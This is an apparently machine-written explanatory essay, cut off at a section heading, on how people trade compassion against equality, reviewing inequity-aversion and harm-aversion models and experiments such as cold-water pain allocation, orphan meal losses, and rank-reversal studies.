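# How people weigh compassion against equality, and whether harm aversion and inequity aversion predict the choice

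## Compassion, equality and the choices that set them against each other

Compassion is concern for the suffering of others, with a wish to reduce it. Equality means that people fare alike, or that they share burdens and benefits evenly. Many people value both, and often the same act serves both. Feeding a hungry family, for example, relieves suffering and reduces inequality. Psychologists, economists and philosophers are interested in cases where the two values conflict, because a person who cares about both must then sacrifice some of one for the other.

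Suppose that either one person must keep a hand in painfully cold water for 120 seconds, or four people must each do so for 45 seconds. The first option causes 120 seconds of pain in total, and the second causes 180. Anyone who wants as little suffering as possible will pick the first, while anyone who wants the burden spread more evenly will pick the second, despite the extra 60 seconds of pain.

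Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, put people in roughly this position. Sixty-eight volunteers in South Korea assigned cold-water pain either to one person or to each member of a group of three or four. The experimenters told them that one of their choices, picked at random, might be carried out on participants in a later study. Each volunteer saw 50 combinations of durations, three times each. They spared the single person in 59 per cent of choices, and on average they accepted about 68 seconds more pain in total to do it. Individuals varied widely around that figure, but few behaved as if only one of the two considerations counted. The volunteers were mostly in their early twenties and came through a university website, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how common the preference is elsewhere.

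### Values and sensitivities

Psychologists define compassion in several ways. Goetz, Keltner and Simon-Thomas (2010), in *Compassion*, define it as "the feeling that arises in witnessing another's suffering", and they add that this feeling makes the witness want to help. They distinguish it from empathy, which is sharing another person's emotion, and distinguish the brief emotion from the lasting trait of being prone to it. *Dimension‐Specific Attentional Sensitivity in Fears of Compassion* adopts Gilbert's definition of compassion as a sensitivity to suffering and a commitment to relieve and prevent it. Because these are separate parts, a person could notice suffering readily but do little about it.

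When compassion conflicts with equality, it is most important to distinguish a person's values from their sensitivities. A value is what someone thinks matters, while a sensitivity is how strongly they react to harm or inequality. To use a sensitivity as a predictor, researchers have to measure it separately from the conflict, for example with a questionnaire. *Free to choose* used a ten-item scale on which people rate how accurately statements such as "I suffer from others' sorrows" describe them. *Functional Polymorphisms in Oxytocin and Dopamine Pathway Genes* likewise treats the compassionate trait as a person's general reactivity to social and emotional stimuli. A high score is evidence that someone reacts strongly to suffering, but much weaker evidence that, on reflection, they rank relieving it above fair shares.

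Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, draws a related distinction between empathic concern, which produces a wish to improve the welfare of someone in need, and the wish to uphold a principle such as justice, which Batson calls principlism. These motives can conflict within one person. In two experiments, Batson and colleagues (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, asked participants to make an allocation that affected other people's welfare, and found that empathy for one of those people could lead a participant to favour that person in breach of justice. Such participants may still have valued justice but felt enough empathy to override it.

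Two sensitivities recur in the research. Harm aversion is how strongly a person dislikes causing or allowing harm to others. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, define it slightly more narrowly as "a distaste for harming others". Inequity aversion, which some papers call inequality aversion, is how strongly a person dislikes unequal outcomes.

### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

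The standard formula for inequity aversion comes from two economists, Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. Write x for a person's own payoff and y for the other person's. The person's utility, meaning the score by which the model ranks outcomes, is then

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

The number a sets how much it hurts to be behind, and b sets how much it hurts to be ahead. Only one of the two penalties can apply at a time. Someone with a = 1 and b = 0.4 who has 10 while the other person has 6 gets a utility of 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 8.4. Splitting the money evenly would give each of them 8 and this person a utility of 8, so they keep the 10. With b = 0.6, the unequal outcome is worth 7.6, so they share. At b = 0.5, the two options are equally good. If the same person has 6 and the other has 10, their utility is 6 − 1 × 4 = 2.

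Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind (a) at least as much as being ahead (b). They also keep b between 0 and 1, because someone with b = 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink a lead. They set no upper limit on a. A person with a = 4 would give up one dollar to cost a richer person 1.25 dollars. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making outcomes more equal by lowering those at the top and helping nobody. A high value of a is therefore not a sign of compassion, and inequity aversion in this sense mixes concern for others with something closer to envy.

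How many people really behave this way is open to doubt. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 small games with 467 participants. Few of them paid to reduce inequality by cutting someone else's payoff, and only a minority did so even when it was free. About half made cheap sacrifices that helped another person and widened the gap. The later review by Fehr and Charness (2024), *Social Preferences*, finds that a considerable majority of people show either inequality aversion or altruism, and that the predominantly selfish are a minority. (The review uses α and β for the weight a person puts on the other's payoff, so that its α is the 1999 formula's a with the sign reversed. Estimates from the two traditions need converting before anyone compares them.)

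The formula does not carry over to the cold-water choice, which is a third-party choice in which the chooser decides how others fare and has no stake. Fehr and Schmidt call their version of inequity aversion "self-centered". With more than two people, each person compares their own payoff with everyone else's and averages the penalties, but does not care as such about gaps among the others. Suppose the chooser has 10 and must decide whether two other people get 5 and 5, or 1 and 9. The chooser is ahead by 5 and 5 in the first case, and by 9 and 1 in the second. Both sum to 10, so the formula gives the two outcomes the same score.

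People do not treat such outcomes as the same. In one of Charness and Rabin's three-person games, 54 per cent of participants gave up 25 units of their own payoff so that all three players would end up level, although the average of the other two had matched their own payoff before the sacrifice. Several formulas make room for this. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* keeps the self-centred penalties and adds a separate one for the amount by which a wrongdoer is ahead of a victim. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) starts from the sum of everyone's utility and adjusts it for how unequal the outcome is, with one parameter for the strength of the adjustment. Charness and Rabin propose what they call a "disinterested" criterion:

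W = δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (sum of all payoffs)

When δ = 0 only the total counts, and when δ = 1 only the worst-off person counts, which is the maximin rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. For burdens, each option's score is δ times the heaviest burden plus (1 − δ) times the total, and the option with the lower score is chosen. In the cold-water example, the single person's 120 seconds score 120 whatever δ is, and the group's option scores 180 − 135δ. Anyone with δ above about 0.44 therefore chooses the group's option and spares the single person.

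W has no term for equality, so a gap between payoffs matters only through the payoff of the worst-off person. One of the three-person games shows why this omission could be a weakness in the theory. A player whose own payoff was fixed could give two others 400 each, or give one 750 and the other 375. Under W, only someone with δ above 0.93 should choose the even split, because it raises the lower payoff by 25 but reduces the total by 325. A fair number of players chose it anyway, either because they were close to pure maximin or because they liked the evenness for its own sake.

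### Conflicts between values, and conflicts with self-interest

Most experiments on harm aversion pose a different problem. In the task that Yu and colleagues describe, participants choose between options that combine money for themselves with painful electric shocks for either themselves or an anonymous stranger. A model estimates harm aversion, κ, from these choices. The value of taking the more harmful and more profitable option is (1 − κ) times the extra money, minus κ times the extra shocks. A person with κ = 0.5 accepts one more shock for one more unit of money, while a person with κ = 0.75 requires three units.

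On average, people in these studies asked for more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. A brain-imaging study that Yu and colleagues report suggests that this preference may partly reflect a dislike of profiting from someone else's pain, and not just the weight people put on suffering. Participants who most favoured the stranger showed weaker responses to money earned by hurting someone else, in a brain region involved in valuation. The preference did not correlate with any brain region's extra response to the stranger's pain. If the score does partly reflect a dislike of such money, it may be of limited use where nobody is paying the chooser.

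Charness and Rabin add self-interest to the disinterested criterion with a second number, λ, which sets how much weight a person gives W relative to their own payoff. So λ describes the trade-off between morality and self-interest, while δ describes the trade-off between the worst-off and the total. Two equally unselfish people can have the same λ but opposite values of δ, and they will disagree about the cold water. The shock task provides evidence about something like λ. Other experiments mix the two trade-offs. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) let people redistribute pain and money between themselves and others. On average, participants moved both towards an equal split. Because they had a share in what they were dividing, an even split could reflect either a liking for equality or a compromise between generosity and self-protection.

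Two moral values can conflict without creating a moral dilemma. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and sees a child collapse in the street. Stopping to help means breaking a promise, but it would be absurd to agonise over that trade-off. They count a choice as a genuine dilemma only if every option has at least some strong moral reason against it and it is morally appropriate to feel torn, both about what to do and about whatever one ends up doing. Some philosophers recognise a narrower class of dilemmas in which every option is wrong, perhaps including the case of a mother who must choose which of her two children will die or else lose both. Others deny that such cases exist.

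By that standard, the cold-water choice is nearly trivial when the two totals are far apart and the single person's burden is only slightly heavier than each of the others'. It becomes a dilemma as the stakes rise and both reasons grow strong. How hard it feels also depends on who is choosing. In a 2012 study by Krosch and others, cited by Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, participants found a choice harder, and expected to worry more about having made a mistake, the more they endorsed the values supporting the option they rejected. People who care about both compassion and equality should therefore find these conflicts harder than people who care about only one.

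### Two readings of compassion

So far compassion has meant minimising total suffering, but it can also mean concern for the person who suffers most. A compassionate onlooker might think that 120 seconds is terrible for one person to go through, and that nobody in the group endures anything like it. Compassion in this sense favours the group option, as equality does, so the conflict is between two kinds of compassion rather than between compassion and equality.

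The second reading often favours the same choice as equality, so many experiments cannot distinguish the two. Zoh and colleagues designed their task so that the single person's burden was never lighter than that of each group member. Sparing the single person therefore never raised the heaviest burden or widened the gaps between people. In the example above, the single-person option leaves four gaps of 120 seconds, and the group option leaves four gaps of 45. The 59 per cent who spared the single person, counted over all choices, could have been following either concern. The study also raises the possibility that they were showing the singularity effect, a tendency to be moved much more by a lone victim than by a crowd, since the person with the heaviest burden was always the one alone.

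To tell equality apart from concern for the worst-off, researchers need a choice in which the equal option is worse for everybody. Roets, Bostyn and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, included such choices in experiments with 946 participants across four samples. Participants distributed bonus or penalty points between two other people. In one set of choices, they could give both people 2 bonus points, one person 6 and the other 4, or one person 7 and the other 2. The 6–4 split has the highest total and gives the worse-off person the most points, so it is the best option on both readings of compassion, while 2–2 is better only in being equal. Yet across bonuses and penalties together, participants chose the equal option about half the time.

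When participants were handing out bonuses, they chose the option with the best total only 25 per cent of the time in each of two samples. When they were handing out penalties, they chose it 58 and 55 per cent of the time. People seem readier to give up an equality that helps nobody when keeping it would cause harm than when it would mean missing a benefit. The two recipients belonged to different groups, sorted by which of two painters they preferred, so an equal split was also a way to avoid playing favourites. But the difference between penalties and bonuses remained, though smaller, when both recipients came from the same group.

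Survey research gives a further hint that the two concerns are separable. *Fairness and Tax Morale in Developing Countries* reports that Cavaillé and Trump found support for redistributing income to be distinct from support for helping the poor and the unemployed, and that empathy is associated with the second kind of support. Support for redistribution seemed to follow people's own prospects of gaining from it, which makes it a doubtful measure of equality as a moral value. Some philosophers think there is only one concern here. On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have.

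How people resolve these conflicts is in dispute. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) contrasts theories on which a person weighs all the values at stake and picks the option with the best balance, with theories on which some values work as vetoes that no amount of competing good can override. If people do weigh values, does their harm aversion or inequity aversion predict which value they will favor, even when no money is involved? Do the weights stay the same from one month to the next, or between penalties and bonuses? And what single rule should a hospital or an AI system follow when the people it serves would divide the cold water differently?

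## The view that each person weighs values with personal weights

On the simplest account of the cold-water choice, people score each option on every value they care about, multiply each score by a personal weight, and add up the results. They then tend to choose the option with the higher sum. Two people who both value compassion and equality may choose differently because one of them puts more weight on equality. People need not do the sum consciously, as the account only requires that their choices follow the pattern such a sum would produce.

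The cold-water results from the experiment by Zoh and colleagues fit this view well. Few participants behaved as if only one value counted. On the whole, participants spared the single person more often as that person's burden grew and less often as the group's total grew, as people would if they were trading one value against the other.

The account can also be tested and found wrong. Once researchers know a person's weights, they can predict which of two unfamiliar options that person should favor. If a third value seems to matter, they can add a term for it and check whether the larger model does better.

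### From sums to choices, and back again

People are not perfectly consistent. Someone who sees the same two options twice may choose differently the second time, especially if the options seem about equally good. Researchers allow for this with the logit choice rule, also called softmax, which turns the difference between two sums into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c × (U_A − U_B)))

U_A and U_B are the sums for options A and B, and c is how consistently the person picks the option with the higher sum. The chance of choosing A is one half when the sums are equal or when c = 0. With c = 1, the chance is 73 per cent if A's sum is 1 point higher than B's and 95 per cent if it is 3 points higher.

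Researchers use this rule to infer a person's weight from their choices. Suppose a volunteer must choose between 120 seconds for one person and 45 seconds for each of four. In Charness and Rabin's criterion, δ is the weight on the heaviest burden and 1 − δ is the weight on the total, so sparing the single person is better by 135δ − 60 points. If the volunteer sees this pair ten times and spares the single person seven times, a δ of 0.57 fits that 70 per cent rate when c is 0.05. If the volunteer is more erratic and c is 0.02, the same rate requires a δ of 0.76. With only one pair, researchers therefore cannot tell whether the volunteer has a mild preference and chooses consistently or has a strong preference and chooses erratically.

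Experimenters therefore vary the pairs. As sparing the single person adds more total pain, most people switch at some point from sparing to not sparing. The switch point shows their weight, and a sharper switch means they choose more consistently. A computer tries many combinations of δ and c and keeps the one that makes the person's whole series of choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. The method can't give a precise weight for someone who always spares the single person, because their weight lies somewhere above the highest the experiment can measure.

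Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Doubling every weight and halving c leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually fix one of these numbers and estimate the rest.

### Taking meals from orphans

Hsu, Anen and Quartz (2008), in *The Right and the Good*, applied this method to a direct conflict between equality and total harm. They recruited 26 adults aged 29 to 55 through Craigslist and gave them short biographies of 60 children in a Ugandan orphanage. Each child started with money for 24 meals. In each of 18 trials, the participant watched an object move across a screen towards a lever, and set the lever to decide whether one child or two other children would lose meals. The choices were real, and the orphanage received $2,279 as a result. Each child appeared only once, so participants could not make up for an unequal choice later.

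Hsu and colleagues assumed that people choose according to

U = total meals − α × Gini coefficient

where α is the person's inequity aversion. The Gini coefficient is a standard index of income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same, and it approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. For three children, it equals the sum of the three gaps between them, divided by three times the total.

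Suppose the options are to take 23 meals from one child or 13 meals from each of the other two. In the first case, the losses are 23, 0 and 0. The gaps between them are 23, 23 and 0, so the Gini coefficient is 46/69, or two thirds. In the second case, the losses are 0, 13 and 13, and the Gini coefficient is 26/78, or one third. Spreading the loss takes three more meals and lowers the coefficient from two thirds to one third. The two options are equally good when α/3 = 3, or α = 9. A person with a higher α takes 13 meals from each of two children, and a person with a lower α takes 23 from one.

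The same calculation gives a break-even α for every pair in the experiment. These are the results for five of the six pairs in which the single child stood to lose 23 meals:

| Meals taken from the other two | Extra meals lost | Fall in Gini coefficient | Break-even α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 and 11 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 12 and 12 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 13 and 13 | 3 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 21 and 3 | 1 | 0.08 | 12 |
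| 21 and 5 | 3 | 0.13 | 23.4 |

Hsu and colleagues estimated an α of 6.95 for the whole group. This is below 9, so the typical participant leaned towards taking 23 meals from the one child.

These figures depend on calculating the Gini coefficient over the meals the children lose. Over the meals they keep (1, 24 and 24 in the first case, 24, 11 and 11 in the second), the break-even α for the same pair is about 24. Giving everybody the same additional amount lowers the coefficient, because the gaps stay the same while the total in the denominator grows, so Hsu and colleagues are mistaken in calling it "translation invariant". Calculating it over losses fits their estimates better, because they could estimate α only between 0 and 23, and the highest break-even value in the experiment is then 23.4. An α of 6.95 is therefore the number of meals traded for one unit of a particular index, and it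 isn't comparable with a weight from a study that measures inequality in another way.

Participants were close to evenly divided. When they could take either 23 meals from one child or 21 and 5 from two others, 38 per cent chose to take from the two. When the second option was to take 13 meals from each of the two, 46 per cent chose it. Both versions of that option take 26 meals in total, so the more even one should be more popular, and it was. But there were only 26 participants, so ten people chose the less even version and twelve chose the more even one.

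An α of 6.95 reproduces both percentages almost exactly if c is about 0.23. A value that low may mean that individuals chose erratically, or that they differed from each other, because fitting one α to 26 people makes their differences look like noise. Hsu and colleagues had too few choices per person to estimate c individually, so they fixed it at 1. Some people's α then came out at the end of the range. The average α was 10.26 for women and 4.69 for men, but there were only nine men and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

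Surprisingly, *Justice in the brain*, a University of Illinois press article, says that participants "overwhelmingly" chose equity over efficiency, and it presents every decision as a conflict between the two. But in six of the 18 trials, both options took the same number of meals, so the more equal option required no loss of efficiency. In another three, taking one extra meal was enough to halve the Gini coefficient. A consistent person with an α of 6.95 would choose the more equal option in those nine trials and reject it in the other nine. Such a person is averse to inequality, as Hsu told the university, but chooses the more equal option only when it takes few or no extra meals.

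The formula also treats a child's twenty-third lost meal as no worse than the first. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. If the last few meals matter most, spreading the loss across children reduces suffering, so α partly measures compassion.

In brain scans from the same experiment, activity in the putamen followed the number of meals under the chosen option, activity in the insula followed inequality, and activity in the caudate followed the combined score. This is roughly what one would expect if the brain registered each value separately and then added them up. But the evidence is indirect, because activity that varies with a quantity may reflect something else that varies with it, such as how upsetting the choice is.

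### Taking money from the richer of two strangers

A model with only two motives will inaccurately describe anyone who has a third. In *Neurocomputational evidence that conflicting prosocial motives guide distributive justice*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2022) designed an experiment to separate three motives: inequity aversion, harm aversion and rank-reversal aversion, a reluctance to let the poorer person overtake the richer one.

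Fifty-seven young adults in China redistributed money between pairs of anonymous strangers. In one trial, a computer had randomly given 15 yuan to person A and 3 yuan to person B. The participant could replace this with one of two more equal divisions. One was 14 yuan for A and 4 for B. The other was 10 for A and 8 for B in one condition, and 8 for A and 10 for B in the other. This second option leaves a gap of 2 yuan in both conditions, so anyone who cared only about inequality would find it equally attractive in both.

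Participants did not. They chose the more equal division 78 per cent of the time when A stayed ahead, but only 38 per cent of the time when B overtook A. (The University of Zurich's *Conflicting Motives Govern Sense of Fairness*, a press summary, goes too far in reporting that people did not choose such divisions.)

The drop could come from reluctance to reverse the ranks or reluctance to take more from A, because putting B ahead also means taking 7 yuan from A when taking 5 would have produced the same gap. To tell these motives apart, Li and colleagues varied the amounts. If people minded only the reversal, the size of A's loss would make no difference once B was ahead. Both motives mattered, and participants chose the more equal division less often when it took more from A.

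Li and colleagues compared eight models of the choices in which ranks would reverse. In the best one, the score of the more equal division relative to the other is

e × (reduction in the gap) − h × (harm to A) − r

Here e is the weight on equality, h is the weight on harm, and r is a fixed penalty for reversing ranks. Harm to A is the money taken from A beyond what was needed to reach the same gap. In the example, this harm is 2 yuan. Moving from 14–4 to 8–10 reduces the gap from 10 to 2, so for someone with the invented weights e = 0.3, h = 0.5 and r = 2, the score is 0.3 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −0.6, and this person prefers 14–4. If the more equal division is 10–8, neither penalty applies, so the score is 2.4 and the person chooses 10–8.

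Li and colleagues tested the models by cross-validation, fitting each model to some of the choices and checking it against the others. A model with inequality alone was 48 per cent accurate, no better than chance. Adding the rank penalty raised accuracy to 54 per cent, and adding harm to both raised it to 75 per cent. A model with inequality and harm but no rank penalty was 73 per cent accurate. The harm term therefore accounts for most of the improvement, at least for choices of the kind the model was fitted to.

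It is less clear whether the term measures harm aversion. All the divisions in a trial share out the same total, so the extra money taken from A always equals the amount by which B ends up ahead (2 yuan in the example). People with a high h may be averse to harming A, or they may dislike a gap more when it's a new one they created.

Li and colleagues also conclude that people mainly object to taking more from A than is necessary. They base this on a comparison with a second model, which counts all the money A loses relative to the less equal division and was 74 per cent accurate. But the two models differ only in the size of the weight on equality. A's whole loss is always half the sum of the two gaps, so raising e by half of h turns one model into the other. Moving from 14–4 to 8–10, for example, costs A 6 yuan, and the gaps are 10 and 2. Any difference in fit must therefore come from the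 fitting procedure or from limits on the weights, and it can't show which kind of harm people have in mind.

Participants with a stronger aversion to inequality also tended to have a weaker aversion to reversing ranks (rank correlation −0.62). Li and colleagues attribute this correlation to the participants rather than to their method, because the method recovered each weight separately in simulations. If they're right, the two motives may be distinct even though their strengths are related.

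The brain scans give mixed support to the idea of three separate motives. Activity in the striatum followed equality, and activity in several other regions, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, followed harm. Activity in the regions that followed harm did not vary with how harm-averse people's choices were, but the strength of the connection between the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum did, weakly. The striatum's response to equality also disappeared when ranks would reverse. This last result fits poorly with a simple weighted sum, in which a given reduction in inequality should count for the same amount whatever else is at stake.

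Other researchers have found the same reluctance to reverse ranks. *Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies*, by Xie, Ho and colleagues, reports that adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed income ranks. Children developed this aversion between the ages of six and seven, about two years after an aversion to inequality. Kim, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Self-interest overrides rank-reversal aversion in resource distribution*, gave 55 participants their own place in the ranking and found the aversion only when the participant's rank stayed the same. A weight estimated from choices about strangers may therefore be a poor guide to what people do when their own position is at risk.

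### Weights and thresholds in the cold-water choice

In the studies of meals and money, the models mostly describe people by how much weight they put on each value. The model that Zoh and colleagues fitted to the cold-water choices adds a different kind of number. Under this model, a person leans towards sparing the single individual when

δ × (E − T) > (1 − δ) × X

E is the single person's excess, meaning how many more seconds they would suffer than each member of the group. X is how many more seconds the group would suffer in total. As in Charness and Rabin's criterion, δ is the weight on the heaviest burden, which makes it a maximin weight. T is the new number, a threshold for how much excess the chooser finds acceptable. (Zoh and colleagues write the threshold with the opposite sign, so their figure of about −10 seconds means that T is 10.)

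For the group as a whole, δ was 0.95 and T was about 10 seconds, so each second of excess beyond the threshold counts as much as 19 extra seconds of total pain. This looks like almost complete priority for the worst-off person, which seems hard to reconcile with participants sparing the single person in only 59 per cent of choices. Without a threshold, someone with a δ of 0.95 would lean towards sparing the single person whenever the excess was more than a nineteenth of the extra total. In the example of 120 seconds for one person or 45 for each of four, the excess is 75 seconds and the extra total is 60.

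The thresholds explain most of the puzzle. Two people who both have a δ of 0.95 can choose differently in that example. If the first has a threshold of 10 seconds, the left side of the inequality is 0.95 × 65, or about 62, and the right side is 0.05 × 60, or 3, so this person spares the single individual. If the second has a threshold of 80 seconds, the left side is 0.95 × −5, which is negative, so this person lets the single individual take the 120 seconds. The thresholds in the experiment ranged from positive to negative. A person with a negative threshold leans towards sparing the single individual even when everyone's burden is the same, unless the extra total is large. With a mix of low and high thresholds and some inconsistency in people's choices, the average can easily be 59 per cent.

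Zoh and colleagues report that δ varied much less between people than the threshold did, but it is hard to judge how much less from the published figures. They give standard deviations of 0.01 for δ and 2.85 seconds for the threshold. These probably describe the uncertainty about the group's averages rather than the spread between people, because a spread of 2.85 seconds around an average of 10 seconds would leave hardly anyone with a negative threshold. A person's δ and threshold do seem to be largely separate, since the correlation between them was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. Brain scans of 52 of the participants also suggest this. Differences in δ went with activity in several regions, including some that people use to think about other minds, while people with similar thresholds had similar patterns of activity in the caudate and the cingulate gyrus.

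There is strong evidence for including both numbers in the model, which fitted much worse when the researchers forced δ to be 0 or 1 and clearly worse when they left out the threshold. The meaning of the threshold is less certain. Zoh and colleagues interpret it as a person's idea of what burden everyone could reasonably agree to, but mathematically it is a constant that pushes a person towards one option or the other, however many seconds are involved. Particular sympathy for lone victims or a general dislike of hurting several people at once would change the same constant.

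If people differ more in their thresholds than in their weights, the usual picture of moral disagreement needs to change. Two people might give nearly the same answer when asked how much the worst-off person matters compared with the total, and still choose differently. Arguments about efficiency would also persuade few people, because for someone with a δ of 0.95, adding 60 seconds to the group's total pain has the same effect as reducing the single person's excess by about three seconds. A questionnaire that measured only how strongly people care about harm could miss the differences in their thresholds, and averaging everyone's δ would hide the disagreement altogether.

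Thresholds might also explain why the orphanage and cold-water studies seem to disagree about the weights. If Hsu's participants judged each option by its heaviest loss and its total loss, with no threshold, anyone whose δ was above 0.23 would rather take 13 meals from each of two children than 23 from one. Yet 54 per cent took the 23 meals from one child. If they chose consistently, their δ would have to be below 0.23, far below 0.95. But with a threshold, a participant who found an excess of 10 meals acceptable would make the same choice whatever their δ. Nobody has fitted a threshold to both tasks with the same participants, so people may simply weigh meals and pain differently.

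### Groups of people with different motives

Some researchers go further and sort people into types. In *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, participants saw how one person had divided 100 tokens with another, often keeping most of them. Participants had 50 tokens and could spend some to punish the divider or help the recipient. Each participant made 300 decisions, covering 100 combinations of inequality, type of intervention (punishing or helping), and the intervention's cost and effectiveness. Because intervening cost them money, the results reflect self-interest as well as moral values.

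The best model combined self-interest with seven other motives. Three were forms of inequity aversion: Fehr and Schmidt's two self-centred penalties, and the separate penalty for the gap between the divider and the recipient. The others included a concern for the total payoff of those two people, and a preference for or against putting the recipient ahead of the divider.

The last two motives were new. The researchers call them inequality discounting, because people behave as though the inequality between others were smaller when intervening is expensive. One form makes it easier for a person to do nothing, while in the other the person acts as though a costly intervention had solved the problem, even if most of the inequality remains. Both forms multiply the weight on inequality by a number that depends on the cost, so the best model is no longer a plain weighted sum.

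On average, participants liked the recipient to overtake the divider, whereas Li's participants disliked reversing ranks. The researchers suggest that people protect existing ranks when the original inequality was due to luck, as it was in Li's experiment, but not when the richer person chose it. If so, a single weight on rank won't fit both experiments.

The 157 students in the laboratory fell into three groups based on their choices. The researchers called 35 per cent of them "justice warriors", who intervened often, especially when inequality was high and the cost was low. Another 18 per cent were "pragmatic helpers", who also intervened often but preferred helping to punishing and took little notice of the inequality or the cost. The remaining 47 per cent were "rational moralists", who rarely intervened unless it was very cheap.

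An online experiment with 1,258 students from more than 60 countries found the same three groups, but they made up only 61 per cent of the sample. A simpler model better described the other 39 per cent, who responded to only one feature of the task, such as the cost, or seemed to choose at random. They also did worse on attention checks, so the researchers suspect they weren't trying hard. That's plausible, though some who looked only at the cost may have been following a simple rule instead of weighing seven motives.

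The types that researchers find also depend on the task they use. Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, ran experiments with 575 people in which taking a bonus meant that another player lost all their points. They found four types of participant: some were always selfish, some were selfish only when doing good meant giving up a lot, some maximised the total and some tried above all to avoid harming others. The total and the worse-off player's points both affected how socially appropriate 75 people rated the possible actions, but only the total clearly affected what 70 other people chose. The weights that describe how people judge actions may therefore not describe what people do.

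In the laboratory experiment of *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, justice warriors, pragmatic helpers and rational moralists differed significantly on only three of the seven motives: the two forms of inequality discounting and the preference for reversing ranks. They did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to inequality between other people or to the total payoff, though with 157 participants the experiment could have missed modest differences. The people who intervened readily and those who hardly ever did differed more clearly in how far a high cost led them to ignore the inequality than in how much they cared about equality.

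## The view that some moral demands cannot be traded

If people always weigh values against each other, a large enough gain in one can make up for any loss in another. Sparing enough people a few seconds of cold water would then justify leaving one person in agony. Many people reject this because they think some demands hold however much good would come from breaking them. *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the Ten Commandments, which include an absolute ban on killing.

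A moral demand that cannot be traded could favour either compassion or equality. One person might refuse to let anybody suffer beyond a certain point, whatever the effect on total suffering. Another might refuse to give some citizens fewer rights than others, even if doing so would relieve a lot of suffering.

### Alarm bells

The best-known psychological version of this view is the dual-process theory of Joshua Greene and others. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) explain it in *Our multi-system moral psychology* with two stories about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to send the trolley towards a single person. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large person off a footbridge into its path. Most people in a large web survey approved of flipping the switch but not of pushing, although both actions kill one person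 and save five. Psychologists call the refusal to push "deontological" because it follows a prohibition, and the choice to push "utilitarian" because it produces the best overall outcome.

According to the theory, the thought of harming someone in a direct, personal way provokes an emotion that works like an alarm bell. Without that alarm, people decide by comparing how many lives are at stake. Cushman and colleagues contrast alarms with emotions that work like a currency. For example, someone who wants ice cream on a hot day can weigh that desire against the wish to stay slim. Disgust at eating faeces works like an alarm, since hardly anyone will trade it off. People can override an alarm with effort, but they do not weigh it against other reasons.

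Cushman and Greene (2012) argue in *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure* that dilemmas are so hard to settle because two separate psychological processes can give different answers to the same question. When this happens, a person will feel dissatisfied whichever answer they choose. They add that when the processes produce absolute demands, people cannot negotiate between those demands. They describe this last idea as speculative and call for a test.

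The main evidence for the theory shows that emotion matters, which is a weaker claim than the theory makes. In one study that Cushman and colleagues describe, six patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion were unusually willing to endorse distressing harms, such as smothering a baby to save a group of villagers. But the damage could equally have reduced a large weight that the patients had placed on not causing harm. In another study, a distracting task slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones, though later experiments have often found no difference in speed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory, still describes it as perhaps the most influential theory from research on these dilemmas.

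### Sacred values

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as a life for money, while a tragic trade-off exchanges one sacred value for another, such as one life for another.

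Tetlock and colleagues asked 228 people to judge a hospital administrator, Robert, and scored their average outrage from 1 to 7. In the taboo version, Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and doctors' salaries. Outrage was 1.51 when he quickly chose Johnny but 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought, so participants objected to his even considering the alternative. They were most outraged, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then kept the money for the hospital. In the tragic version, Robert had one liver and had to choose between two equally sick boys. Here participants were less outraged when he thought for a long time (3.18) than when he decided quickly (4.37).

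A conflict between compassion and equality is usually tragic in this sense, since both options affect people's lives and neither involves selling anything. These results give little reason to expect people to refuse to weigh the two. People may even respect someone who agonises over the choice. The conflict could become taboo if one side seemed to be about money, for instance if a hospital defended unequal treatment as a way to cut costs.

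Communities also disagree about what is sacred. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked students from campus political groups about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians hardly minded.

Outrage is also a poor guide to what people will do themselves. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict their declarations that a value has infinite weight. Tetlock reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003) that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a routine or tragic one. For example, if the hospital's million dollars would pay for equipment that saves other children, Robert is again choosing between lives.

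### Strict orders, vetoes and weights

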